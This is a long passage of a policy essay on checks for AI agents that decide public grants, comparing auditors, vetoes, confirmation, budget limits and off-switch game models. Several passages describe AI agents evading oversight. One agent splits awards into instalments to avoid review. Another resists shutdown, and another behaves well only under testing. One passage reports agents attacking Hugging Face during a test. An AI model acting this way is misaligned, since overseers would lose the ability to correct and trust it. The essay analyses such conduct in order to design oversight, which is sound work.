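Even a much larger team would not catch the misreading of "current", because it would be in the ministry's files and settings, and METR has no access to customers' data. Embedded evaluators can check the developer, but the digital unit would need its own overseer. METR also cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Its influence comes from publication and from the embarrassment Anthropic would face if it ended the arrangement after a critical report.

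### Auditors by promise and by law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, extends the promise of outside scrutiny to more companies. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

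A voluntary accord can start at once, and companies may show more to an auditor they trust than to one they are fighting in court. A public promise to a President also has some force, especially for companies that want his goodwill. But nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord. A company that may choose its auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The President would appoint the official who oversees the accord. That official could put pressure on the companies, but would be a poor check on a government that was using their models.

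Illinois SB 315 requires outside audits by law. Anthropic backed the bill, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under a statute, unlike the accord, a company cannot cancel an audit because it expects bad news. But requiring an audit does not by itself make the auditor independent. If the company still selects and pays her, she has the same reason to please it. A legislature can reduce this problem by having a public body assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a common fund, or by barring companies from dismissing an auditor during an audit.

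A state law of this kind also applies to developers, so it can't be relied on to protect people from the organisations that use their models. An auditor might certify that the ministry's model was safe against misuse by terrorists without asking how the digital unit had defined "current".

Some American officials and executives favour a body to oversee AI companies that would fall between a private auditor and a public regulator. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees securities brokers under a government agency's supervision. AI companies would have to join the body, fund it and follow its rules, and a government agency could veto its actions. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that this would be unconstitutional because people who exercise executive power must hold a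 proper government appointment. Morgan repeats an argument from a brief against FINRA by the Washington Legal Foundation, the advocacy group Morgan works for, so this is a claim about what courts should decide. If courts accepted it, a private overseer could be independent of the President only by giving up the power to bind companies.

Amodei now wants more than voluntary arrangements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes federal legislation that would cover both audits and embedded evaluators. The Decoder reports that he has also called for a government agency that could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks. Such an agency would be far more independent of developers than METR is, because developers would neither choose it nor be able to send it away. After *Slaughter*, though, the President could probably dismiss its head. The agency could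 therefore protect the public more reliably from a reckless company than from a President who wanted a dangerous model for his own purposes.

### A developer that refuses certain uses

A developer can check a government's power by refusing to let it use a model in certain ways. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense has made whether it may do so a practical question. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a security danger. According to O'Keefe, the debate includes whether governments should use language models in lethal autonomous weapons, and who decides what a contract permitting "any lawful use" allows. On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. Such an order protects one side until the court decides the case, so it did not settle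 whether a developer may refuse.

The case for letting developers refuse starts with the officials whom software would replace. O'Keefe points out that soldiers and civil servants have their own values, a duty to obey the law, and reason to fear prosecution if they help a President break it. An AI agent might have none of these reasons to resist an abuse, and it could do the work of a whole department. A developer's refusal would restore a little of the resistance lost when those officials were replaced. The developer also knows the model's weaknesses better than anyone in government does, and it doesn't depend on a minister for its position.

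The developer's independence is less secure than this suggests. A government customer can stop buying its products, and the designation shows that the government can do more than that. Companies that depend heavily on public contracts may drop their conditions before any dispute begins. Others may offer a model without conditions to win the business, in which case the developer can keep its own model out of a weapon but can't prevent the weapon from being built.

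Another objection is that nobody elected the company. It answers mainly to its owners, who may want it to refuse lawful work that would embarrass them or accept harmful work that pays well. A government would have good reason to resist letting one supplier decide which of its policies to carry out. O'Keefe would leave many of these questions to Congress, which is accountable to voters.

The developer's refusal is poorly suited to everyday mistakes, because withdrawing the ministry's model would stop the sound decisions along with the wrong ones. The developer also probably wouldn't discover the misreading of "current", since the ministry holds the files. And if the fault lay in the model, the developer would be judging its own work.

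### Vetoes for the people affected

None of the overseers described so far is affected by the AI system's decisions. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose giving a veto to people who are. They focus on the military use of AI research and argue that ethics statements and review boards achieve little when nobody has the authority to refuse. Communities that face automated targeting or surveillance would share control of bodies that could block the transfer or deployment of research. A veto would require a trigger defined in advance, such as credible military integration, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups or a breach of international law. The proposal also includes appeals and protection against retaliation.

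The proposal has an advantage in evidence because people who live with a system may notice harms that neither its operator nor an outside expert would think to measure. They also have the strongest reason to object. At the ministry, rural applicants would have more reason than anyone else to ask whether the agent was favouring the city.

Sahoo and colleagues support the idea with a mathematical model and with precedents from other fields. In the model, responsibility becomes harder to enforce as more organisations take part in a decision. The enforceable share is α^(n−1)/n, where n is the number of organisations and α is the chance that each one coordinates with the rest. With six organisations and α at 0.95, the share is about 13%. The model is a useful statement of why shared responsibility tends to disappear, but it cannot show that a veto would work, because the researchers set the share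 with a veto at 100%.

The precedents are better evidence, though not all of them are vetoes. In the United States, researchers whose institutions receive federal money may not begin a study on human subjects until an institutional review board approves it. This veto comes early enough to prevent harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and refuse to certify that a state is complying with its obligations, but it has to refer violations to the UN Security Council. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that states with a veto there can shield themselves and their allies. They also concede that review boards vary in quality and that institutions can capture the boards they house.

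Their own example of a committee shows how easily a community could lose its veto when the rules are drafted. A funding agency would require each university to set up a committee with at least two faculty members, one ethicist or policy expert, and two representatives of communities that the research might affect. If a committee with only these five members decided by majority vote, the two representatives could not block anything alone. They would hold a veto only if the rules let one of them, or both together, refuse on behalf of the whole committee.

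Someone would also have to decide who speaks for a community. If the ministry offered rural applicants a veto over changes to the agent's instructions, the best-organised candidates might come from a business association whose members already received many of the grants. They could use the veto to protect their own share, including against poorer applicants in the same district. Sahoo and colleagues recognise that hostile actors might capture the bodies they propose. Narrow triggers would limit the damage by requiring a representative to point to a particular kind of harm, and an appeal would let others challenge an unfounded refusal. But whoever heard the appeal would have the final say, so a university that appointed that person could quietly take back the veto.

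## Which checks on elected bodies carry over to automated agents

Many proposals for overseeing AI agents borrow from constitutions, which let courts, second chambers and presidents block what an elected body wants to do. The argument for borrowing has four premises:

1. An AI agent with broad authority holds power over people much as an elected body does.
2. Constitutional checks restrain elected bodies well enough to be worth copying.
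3. The same checks would work on an AI agent, either because it has the features they depend on or because something else can do the same job.
4. Blocking an AI agent is at least as legitimate as blocking an elected body.

If all four hold, anyone who hands broad authority to an AI agent should place similar checks on it.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) defends something close to the first premise. It argues that regulators misclassify advanced AI when they treat it as a product or as infrastructure. Because some systems already screen job applicants and decide on loans with little human involvement, the paper proposes treating such systems as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among the four. This classification is based on what the systems do and doesn't imply that they are conscious or should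 be legal persons.

The ministry's agent has power over applicants, since a refusal harms them whether an agent or an official issues it. But it has no power against the minister, who can withdraw its authority at any time, whereas a president cannot withdraw a legislature's authority. The agent is therefore part of one branch of government, and calling it a separate actor could make it easier for the minister to blame it for her own policy.

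The second premise is hard to test, because nobody can observe how the same country would have fared without its second chamber. O'Keefe concedes that legislative ambition has not checked presidential ambition as the American framers imagined, though he still considers it indispensable. The third and fourth premises need closer examination.

### What the checks depend on

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison argued that each branch of government needs the constitutional means and the "personal motives" to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who defends the Senate's powers also defends her own importance. Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government, but he added rivalry between the branches because experience had shown that elections were not enough.

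An AI agent has no career to protect, so its principal can do little to influence it with bonuses and penalties. Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that designing agents to respond to such incentives could make matters worse. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Kolt also thinks incentives often address the wrong problem, because human delegates tend to cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence, especially on tasks unlike those in their training data. A bonus would not have corrected the ministry agent's misreading of "current", because the agent was applying the definition it had.

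Rivalry can still work as a check if the overseer is ambitious. An opposition politician who hopes to embarrass the minister has a strong motive to find the 100 wrongful refusals, whether or not the risk of exposure changes the agent's behavior. But rivalry loses its deterrent effect. Legislators who expect a veto often rewrite the bill beforehand, so a president can influence many bills by vetoing a few. An agent will keep issuing the same kind of refusal after an overseer blocks one, unless the operator changes its instructions or gives it a record of the block.

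Constitutional checks also depend on elected bodies making few decisions, slowly and in public. A national legislature typically passes a few hundred laws a year at most, and it debates them in public, so opponents and journalists have time to read them. The ministry's agent makes about one decision a minute, day and night, and most of the files are private. Kolt expects monitoring at such speeds to be costly. He quotes three other law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price, on the circularity of asking humans to monitor systems built to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they could fail in the same ways.

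However, overseers can collect evidence from an AI agent that they could not get from a politician. Kolt notes that agents can record their activities automatically and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. For example, an overseer could take the file of someone the ministry had refused, delete the grant that ended in March, and run the application again. If the agent now approved it, the old grant had probably caused the refusal. The overseer would need to use the same version of the agent with the same settings, and run the test several times in case the answers varied. This test gives better evidence than the agent's own account of its reasoning, which Kolt warns may not reflect how it reached the decision.

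### Eight checks compared

**Confirmation.** O'Keefe points out that the US Senate confirms only senior officials because it would have little time for other business if it had to approve every employee. If a few AI systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head, and he proposes congressional approval on that basis. Lawmakers could learn more about an agent than about a nominee, because they could have it decide 10,000 old applications with known correct outcomes and count its errors in each district.

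An operator can quickly change an agent's model or instructions after it is approved, so Senate-style confirmation would have to cover a particular version with particular settings, and lapse when either changed substantially. Lawmakers would also lose the assurance they get from a nominee's personal promise, which is backed by the risk of prosecution for lying to the Senate, because an agent that behaves well only during tests faces no such penalty.

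**Bicameral consent.** Madison wanted two legislative chambers with "different modes of election, and different principles of action", so that they would be as little connected as possible. The ministry could similarly require a second agent to agree with the first. If the second agent also had a 2% error rate, but its mistakes were unrelated to the first agent's, it would dispute about 196 of the 200 wrong decisions a week and about 196 of the 9,800 sound ones. Someone would have to settle those 392 cases. A copy of the first agent with the same definition of "current" would catch none of the 100 wrongful refusals. The second agent therefore needs instructions written outside the digital unit, and preferably a different developer. Even then, their agreement would only be evidence that a decision was accurate, and could not represent the consent of two sets of voters.

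**Executive veto.** The veto carries over better to acts that are few and large, such as a change to the agent's standing instructions, because no overseer could consider 10,000 decisions a week one at a time, as a president can with bills. People write those instructions, so they can anticipate a veto and redraft, as legislators do. Like Hamilton, Madison feared that the holder of an absolute veto would use it too rarely. He also feared that the holder would abuse it on extraordinary occasions. A veto over instructions carries both risks, because an overseer might hesitate to delay a whole programme over a small defect, or might delay it to extract a favour.

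Judicial review already extends to automated decisions, as Sonia Katyal shows in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In West Virginia, a disabled woman's Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. A federal court found that the contractor had not disclosed the factors in the algorithm or given an individual reason for the result. In Houston, teachers challenged secret software that scored their performance and had led to twelve dismissals. Experts who saw the source code concluded that the teachers could not meaningfully verify their scores. The case settled a few months after the court accepted the teachers' concerns about fair procedure.

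Both cases suggest that the ministry's agent must record the rule and facts behind each decision for a court to review it properly. Correction could then be quicker than with human staff, because a new definition of "current" would govern every later application at once. But judges sometimes strike down a decision because the official had an improper motive. That ground is of little use against an agent, so a court would have to judge the agent's decisions by their effects or examine the motives of the people who instructed it.

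**Budget control.** According to O'Keefe, early Congresses decided the exact number of troops and even their daily rations. That kind of control restrains an executive that needs money to hire people, but halving the ministry's staff budget might not reduce the agent's output at all. A limit on what the agent can pay out is more useful. If the ministry's bank transfers no more than 5 million euros a week on the agent's orders, the ministry cannot lose more than that in a week, however badly the agent malfunctions. The bank enforces the limit, so the limit does not depend on the agent's cooperation. However, once the money has run out, the limit blocks sound awards as well as mistaken ones.

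**Fixed terms.** Politicians who want another term have a reason to behave well before an election. An agent gains nothing from renewal, so an expiry date would not improve its behaviour. The date would still ensure that the agent's authority lapsed unless someone renewed it. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for particularly risky systems. The ministry should also end the term early if the law changes. Renewal could easily become a formality, though, once the ministry had dismissed the caseworkers who could take over.

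**Recall.** Some constitutions let voters remove an official before her term ends. The ministry could let, say, 500 applicants force a review of the agent, but nearly all the signatures would come from people the agent had refused. Those who had wrongly received money would have no reason to sign, so the threat of recall would push the digital unit towards approving too many applications. An error rate measured on a random sample would be a fairer trigger. Removing an agent can be much faster than removing a politician, because the operator can cut off the agent's access without a vote. Kolt cautions that shutting down an agent may be very expensive when a lot depends on it, and that a capable agent might resist.

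In a United States impeachment, the House of Representatives brings the charges and the Senate tries them, so the accuser is not also the judge. The same division would be just as useful in an inquiry into a serious failure by an AI agent. A slow trial protects an official's reputation and the voters' choice. Neither concern applies to an agent, so an overseer can suspend it before investigating.

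Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter a system that places no value on money, freedom or reputation. Removing an agent also achieves less than removing a president, whose successor will at least have different views. A replacement agent would refuse the same 100 people if the digital unit set it up with the same definition of "current". The inquiry has to extend to the officials who wrote the definition, because they, unlike the agent, have careers to lose.

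### Agencies and central banks as models

A system that decides grant applications is much more like an agency that handles benefit claims than a legislature. Like the system, the agency's staff are unelected, apply rules to thousands of cases and know more about those cases than their superiors do. Agencies have developed checks suited to that volume, including written reasons, appeals and audits of random samples. The ministry could adopt these checks with fewer changes than an election or a veto would need.

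Central banks show how to hold an unelected expert to a measurable goal. The UK government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank's governor must write an open letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point. The ministry could likewise require the digital unit to explain publicly any week in which outside auditors put the agent's error rate above 3%. This would work for the income limit and the rule on current grants, but not for the instruction to fund the projects that will do most for the region, because there is no agreed measure of that.

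Central banks are also independent of ministers, largely so that politicians cannot cut interest rates to win an election. This protection suits the agent's overseer, but the agent should not have it, since its principal must be able to correct it. Madison expected that permanent tenure would soon destroy judges' sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them, which is a merit in a reviewer but would be a serious defect in a delegate. A benefits agency is therefore the better model for the agent, and a court or central bank is the better model for the people who check it.

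### Whether blocking an agent needs less justification

When unelected judges strike down a law, they override the choice of elected legislators. The American legal scholar Alexander Bickel called this the *counter-majoritarian difficulty* in 1962, and it is one reason courts usually defer to legislatures. Nobody elected the ministry's agent, so an overseer who blocks one of its decisions does not seem to override anyone's vote, and should need less justification than a judge who strikes down a law.

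Katyal goes further and argues that automated decisions create the same danger that justifies courts in overruling legislatures. She builds on John Hart Ely's *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), which argued that judges should intervene when the political process breaks down, either because those in power shut others out or because a majority systematically disadvantages a minority out of hostility or prejudice. In Katyal's view, an AI system trained on unrepresentative data leaves minorities out in a similar way. She wants reviewers who are institutionally separate from the system, and quasi-judicial bodies where lawsuits would be too difficult.

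This supports review of patterns such as the agent's lower approval rate for rural applicants, who had no say in its design. But the parallel with Ely is incomplete, because his second kind of breakdown involves hostility or prejudice, while the agent approves more city applications only because city applicants write fuller forms. Katyal acknowledges that an algorithm can have unequal effects that its designer did not intend, so her reviewers would need a standard based on effects.

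Her main example of separation is weak. She cites the impact assessments that European data protection law requires for risky processing, and treats the "controller" responsible for them as separate from the organisation that processes the data. But the law defines the controller as whoever decides why and how to process the data. Here that would be the ministry, which would be assessing its own system.

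In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) give good reasons to doubt that a government's agent gains a mandate by learning from surveys what the public wants. They examine tools that summarise a population's opinions, including some that use language models to predict which statements people would endorse. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it, so every summary depends on choices about whom to ask and how to combine the answers. They would let such summaries guide public debate but warn against using them to make binding decisions. Surveys might improve the agent's decisions, but they would not give the people it refused a way to vote it out.

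The more serious objection to the legitimacy argument is that the minister has a mandate and acts through the agent. If she promised voters that she would favour small theatres over sports clubs, and told the agent to do so, an overseer who vetoed the theatre awards out of a preference for sport would be blocking an election promise as well as a piece of software. Madison's distrust of any power independent of society applies to an overseer who answers to nobody, since such a power might side with an unjust majority as easily as with a wronged minority, or turn against both.

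Whether a veto defeats a mandate depends on whose choice it blocks. Nobody chose to refuse the 100 people whose grants had ended, so an overseer who blocks those refusals enforces the ministry's own rule. If the minister then issued a new rule barring anyone who had received a grant this year, the same refusals would be her policy, and the overseer should block them only if they were unlawful.

The minister cannot decide 10,000 applications a week herself. To protect the mandate, she could have the power to reverse any veto based on policy by publishing, in her own name, the rule that justifies the agent's decision. Voters would then know whom to blame. Having to publish the rule would not restrain a minister who wanted to break the law, so only a court should be able to reverse a veto for unlawfulness.

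### Officials who can refuse

The objection also overlooks that an elected government, before it had AI agents, depended on officials and soldiers who could refuse to carry out its wishes. Lawfare discusses a hypothetical case from Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders a Navy unit to assassinate a political rival. Whether or not the president could be prosecuted, the members of the unit would have a legal duty to disobey. The law professor Jack Goldsmith described the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates as "a very powerful check" on executive officials.

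*Law-Following AI*, an earlier article that O'Keefe co-wrote, calls AI agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and argues that they may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human employees would. O'Keefe adds that such systems could act in unison and hide the evidence. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a related concern that AI agents in law enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to the people who control them.

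Whether anyone reports an unlawful order depends on how many people must carry it out, as well as on their courage. Suppose a minister gives such an order to 200 caseworkers, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). If a single agent replaces them, there may be nobody left in the chain to report it. An outside veto would restore some of the resistance that automation removed, so an elected minister cannot fairly object that such a check is wholly new.

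Automation removes an opportunity for people to refuse, but that protection is easy to overrate because people often failed to use it. Colleagues influence one another, so their chances of speaking up are not independent. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued welfare recipients for years, although many officials worked on it.

Designers could instead build the agent to refuse some orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that they morally ought to, but concedes that people disagree about which orders an AI system should refuse. O'Keefe thinks a rule to obey the law would leave gaps, because the law does not cover every case and a capable system would be good at finding loopholes. Copies of one agent will also tend to refuse or comply together, whereas human workers vary more, and a government that controls the agent's design could remove the built-in refusal. The agent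 would still need an overseer outside the chain of command, and her work would be easier if the agent did not try to avoid her.

### When an agent would accept a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI system would have an incentive to let a person stop it. In the model, a robot's objective is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for her to allow or stop it.

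The ministry's agent can stand in for the robot. Suppose that 98% of the awards it proposes are sound and that each sound award produces a net benefit of 1,000 euros. The other 2% are mistaken and each causes a net loss. The agent knows these proportions but not which awards are mistaken. The average benefit per proposed award then depends on whether it waits, and for whom:

| The agent's choice | A mistaken award loses 1,000 euros | A mistaken award loses 10,000 euros |
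|---|---|---|
| Pays without waiting | 960 | 780 |
| Waits for a reviewer who never errs | 980 | 980 |
| Waits for a reviewer who misjudges 5% of awards | 930 | 921 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for a perfect reviewer is always at least as good as acting alone, because she stops only harmful awards. With the smaller loss, a reviewer who misjudges 5% of awards does more harm than good, because she prevents most of the mistaken awards but blocks 49 sound ones for every 1,000 proposals. An agent acting only for the ministry's benefit would therefore bypass her. It would wait only for a reviewer who erred less than 2% of the time, the agent's own error rate. If a mistaken award loses 10,000 euros, the agent would wait for any reviewer who erred less than about 17% of the time.

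Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to wait for human review as Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0). U is the value of the act, π(U) is the probability that the human allows an act of that value, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the expected value of the better alternative, either acting immediately or switching off. They also model a human who errs more often when little is at stake, an assumption more favorable to the reviewer than a flat 5% error rate.

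The result depends heavily on the agent's uncertainty. If the agent were certain that an award was sound, it would gain nothing by consulting a reviewer who might wrongly block it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The same logic is worrying at the ministry, because an agent that was certain of its definition of "current" would treat every correction of those 100 refusals as the reviewer's mistake, and her best interventions would make her look less reliable to it.

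Designers cannot solve this by making the agent doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too certain has less reason to accept correction from an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. At the ministry, an overly uncertain agent would send its reviewer more questions than they could handle.

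The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that even a perfectly rational human may not get full deference. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The code is equally likely to suit an old or a new operating system, and so is the user's computer. Only the assistant knows which code it has, and only the user knows which system she runs. The payoffs are:

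| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user decides knowing only which system she has. Her best policy is to refuse on the old system, where running the code averages −1, and agree on the new one, where it averages +2, for an overall average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 1.75. It then bypasses her in half of all cases, including some where the code fails, because the gains in other cases outweigh those losses.

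Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the human without loss when the human sees everything the assistant sees. This gives the ministry another reason to show the overseer all of the agent's evidence. But showing her only some of it may not help, because Garber and colleagues also found cases in which the assistant defers less to a better-informed human. The best division of decisions between the two can change when either learns something new.

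Both models assume that the agent shares the human's goal and that asking her costs nothing. A small cost can reverse the result. If each wait cost 30 euros, even the perfect reviewer in the first column would reduce the average benefit from 960 to 950 euros. Developers also do not generally build today's agents to maximise an uncertain estimate of their principal's interests, so the models are more useful as advice to designers than as predictions.

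The ministry should therefore enforce a veto outside the agent, for example by having the bank hold each payment. Even then, the more often the overseer blocked sound awards, the more an agent rewarded for completing awards would gain by splitting them into instalments too small to reach her for review.

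## Consent before an AI system is deployed

Although the ministry's agent could avoid a veto on large awards by paying them in instalments, it could not avoid a veto on whether it may start work, because the overseer would make that decision once, before the agent had handled any applications. If she noticed at that stage that the agent misreads "current", she would protect all 100 people it would wrongly refuse each week. If she missed the error, the refusals would continue with her consent until somebody reconsidered the decision.

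### O'Keefe's proposal

O'Keefe models his scheme on the Senate's confirmation of senior officials, but he would give this kind of veto to both houses of the US Congress.

Congress would begin by listing "Protected Use Cases", areas of government where misuse of AI could threaten the constitutional order and remedies would come too late. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and domestic military use. He imagines a system that combines camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It might find thousands of real offences, but a malicious government could also use it against opponents while sparing allies, and defendants find selective prosecution very hard to prove. Many agencies' work would stay off the list, probably including a grants programme like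 the ministry's.

A statute would then ban AI in the listed areas unless Congress had authorised it, much as the Posse Comitatus Act keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement. O'Keefe would exempt narrow AI systems, which he thinks are unlikely to displace civil servants on a destabilising scale. He would also exempt testing and development, since an agency cannot describe a system to Congress before building it. He recognises that an agency might call a working system a test, and expects careful drafting to prevent that. The statute would also have to limit what a system under test can access, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

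Congress would fund prototypes generously so that vendors would take part despite the risk of rejection. Once a prototype was ready, the president would send Congress a proposal covering the models, the safeguards, the test results, who could use the system and for which purposes, and which changes the agency could make later. After negotiation and amendment, Congress would pass an ordinary law permitting that one deployment, and the ban would still cover every other system.

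The law could include an expiry date, require regular reports, and void the approval if the agency breached any safeguard. Federal employees who wilfully deployed an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who wilfully helped them. O'Keefe compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has appropriated. Federal prosecutors work under the President, though, so an employee who deployed an illegal system on the President's orders might not expect charges while that President was in office.

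O'Keefe prefers approving individual AI systems to writing general rules because Congress cannot foresee every design choice, but can more easily assess claims about a particular system. Congress could also reject a system for reasons that a statute could not have specified in advance, such as the system's poor judgement in cases where the law gives no answer. But members could also reject a sound system for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as its vendor employing nobody in their states.

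### Why consent takes a full statute

The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) rules out the simpler option of letting one house of Congress, or a committee, refuse a deployment by resolution. Congress had allowed the attorney general to suspend a deportation, subject to a veto by either house. Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, won a suspension in 1974. In December 1975, three days before the deadline for a veto, the House of Representatives vetoed his suspension and five others. A committee had reviewed 340 cases, but the full House passed the resolution without a printed text, a debate or a recorded vote.

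In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the veto was an act of legislation because it overruled the attorney general and required Chadha's deportation. It therefore needed the agreement of both houses and had to go to the President for signature or veto. Justice White argued in dissent that modern government needed more flexible ways to keep the branches in balance. Justice Powell, writing separately, agreed with the result but hesitated over the ruling's breadth because Congress had written such vetoes into hundreds of statutes since the 1930s.

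O'Keefe's approvals would satisfy *Chadha* because they are ordinary laws. But under the ruling, once Congress had approved a system, it could not let a committee approve later changes or withdraw its consent by resolution. To end an approval early, Congress would have to pass another law, which the President could veto, so stopping a system he wanted to keep would take two thirds of each house. An expiry date avoids this difficulty because the approval ends unless both houses vote to renew it, and the President cannot veto their failure to do so.

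Congress is much weaker when its silence counts as consent, as the Congressional Review Act of 1996 shows. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can cancel them by a joint resolution that passes both houses and goes to the President, as *Chadha* requires. But the act makes the process faster in the Senate, where a simple majority is enough, instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, if the Senate votes within 60 legislative days. Congress apparently can only cancel a rule, not amend it, and the agency may not then issue one that is "substantially the same" without new authority.

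Congress used the act once in its first 20 years, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). Ballotpedia (2025) counts 42 successful resolutions by December 2025, 22 of them from that year. Most came soon after a change of president, when the new president was willing to cancel his predecessor's rules. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center found that members of Congress introduced 208 resolutions against 122 rules in 2023 and 2024. None became law, and President Biden vetoed 11, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. Because Congress usually needs the president's agreement to cancel a rule under the 1996 act, a similar power to disapprove AI systems would do little to stop a sitting president's own systems. O'Keefe's default ban would instead require the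 president to get Congress's agreement before deploying a system.

The act covers only rules, yet in 2025 Congress used it to cancel three waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards. The Senate's parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had both concluded that the waivers were not rules. An article in The Regulatory Review calls the cancellation a breach of the act. Its co-author Richard Revesz helped to run the Biden administration's regulatory policy, so he is not neutral, but the conclusions of the parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office support him. This history suggests that O'Keefe's scheme would lead to similar disputes over whether a system was "narrow" or only "under test". A majority that supported the President could interpret both terms generously.

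### Review inside the executive

Caputo calls Congress "structurally incapable of overseeing the administrative state" because its members have too little time and too few staff. He proposes that a central office review high-impact AI systems, alongside auditors inside and outside each agency. His model is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews significant regulations. Either OIRA or a new unit within its parent body, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), could do this work.

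The office would concentrate on systems that affect many people, make high-stakes decisions, or work in areas such as policing, immigration and public benefits. It would spend little time on a chatbot that answers common questions. Each agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording what the system decides, the data it relies on, its error rates for different groups, how it performed under attack, who is responsible for it and how it has changed. Courts could later use the dossier to decide how far to defer to the agency.

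A central reviewer could notice that two agencies had the same problem, and could reach a decision without assembling a majority in two chambers. But it would work for the President. Under Biden, OIRA showed both competence and loyalty by timing rules partly to protect them from the next Congress. Of more than 100 major rules issued in the vulnerable period without a court-approved deadline, Congress cancelled only two, according to The Regulatory Review. An office that good at protecting a president's programme might be reluctant to refuse an AI system he had promised to deploy.

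Current American practice gives outsiders less power than either proposal. The main rules are in OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services, among other things. It presumes that many uses are high-impact, including assessing applications for important benefits and loans. An American version of the ministry's agent would probably be among them.

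Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment, and the reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. The reviewer has no veto, so the official can sign despite the reviewer's objections.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements after finding in writing that complying would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary where the law allows, and recertify the waiver every year. These limits are useful, but the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The officer can also exempt pilots of limited scale and duration. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and its rules on high-impact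 AI do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

The strongest provision orders agencies to stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. The deadline was April 2026. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that around that time several agencies edited their public lists of AI uses, some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label. Agencies also listed 110 uses that are presumed high-impact under the memorandum but that they had decided were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that this is hard to judge when software informs a human decision. She thought it much easier to ask whether the AI was involved at all.

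Congress and the public can seldom tell whether the required reviews took place. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which reorganises the government's data, counts 37 high-impact uses with a completed independent review and 90 with one in progress. Agencies gave no answer for the other 318, some of which may have been reviewed.

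### How many approvals Congress could handle

The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. Of these, 445 are high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The total overstates how much AI the listed agencies are running, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells them to include planned, trial and retired uses. AI Analytics counts 1,040 as deployed. The inventory also leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which would run many of the systems that worry O'Keefe most.

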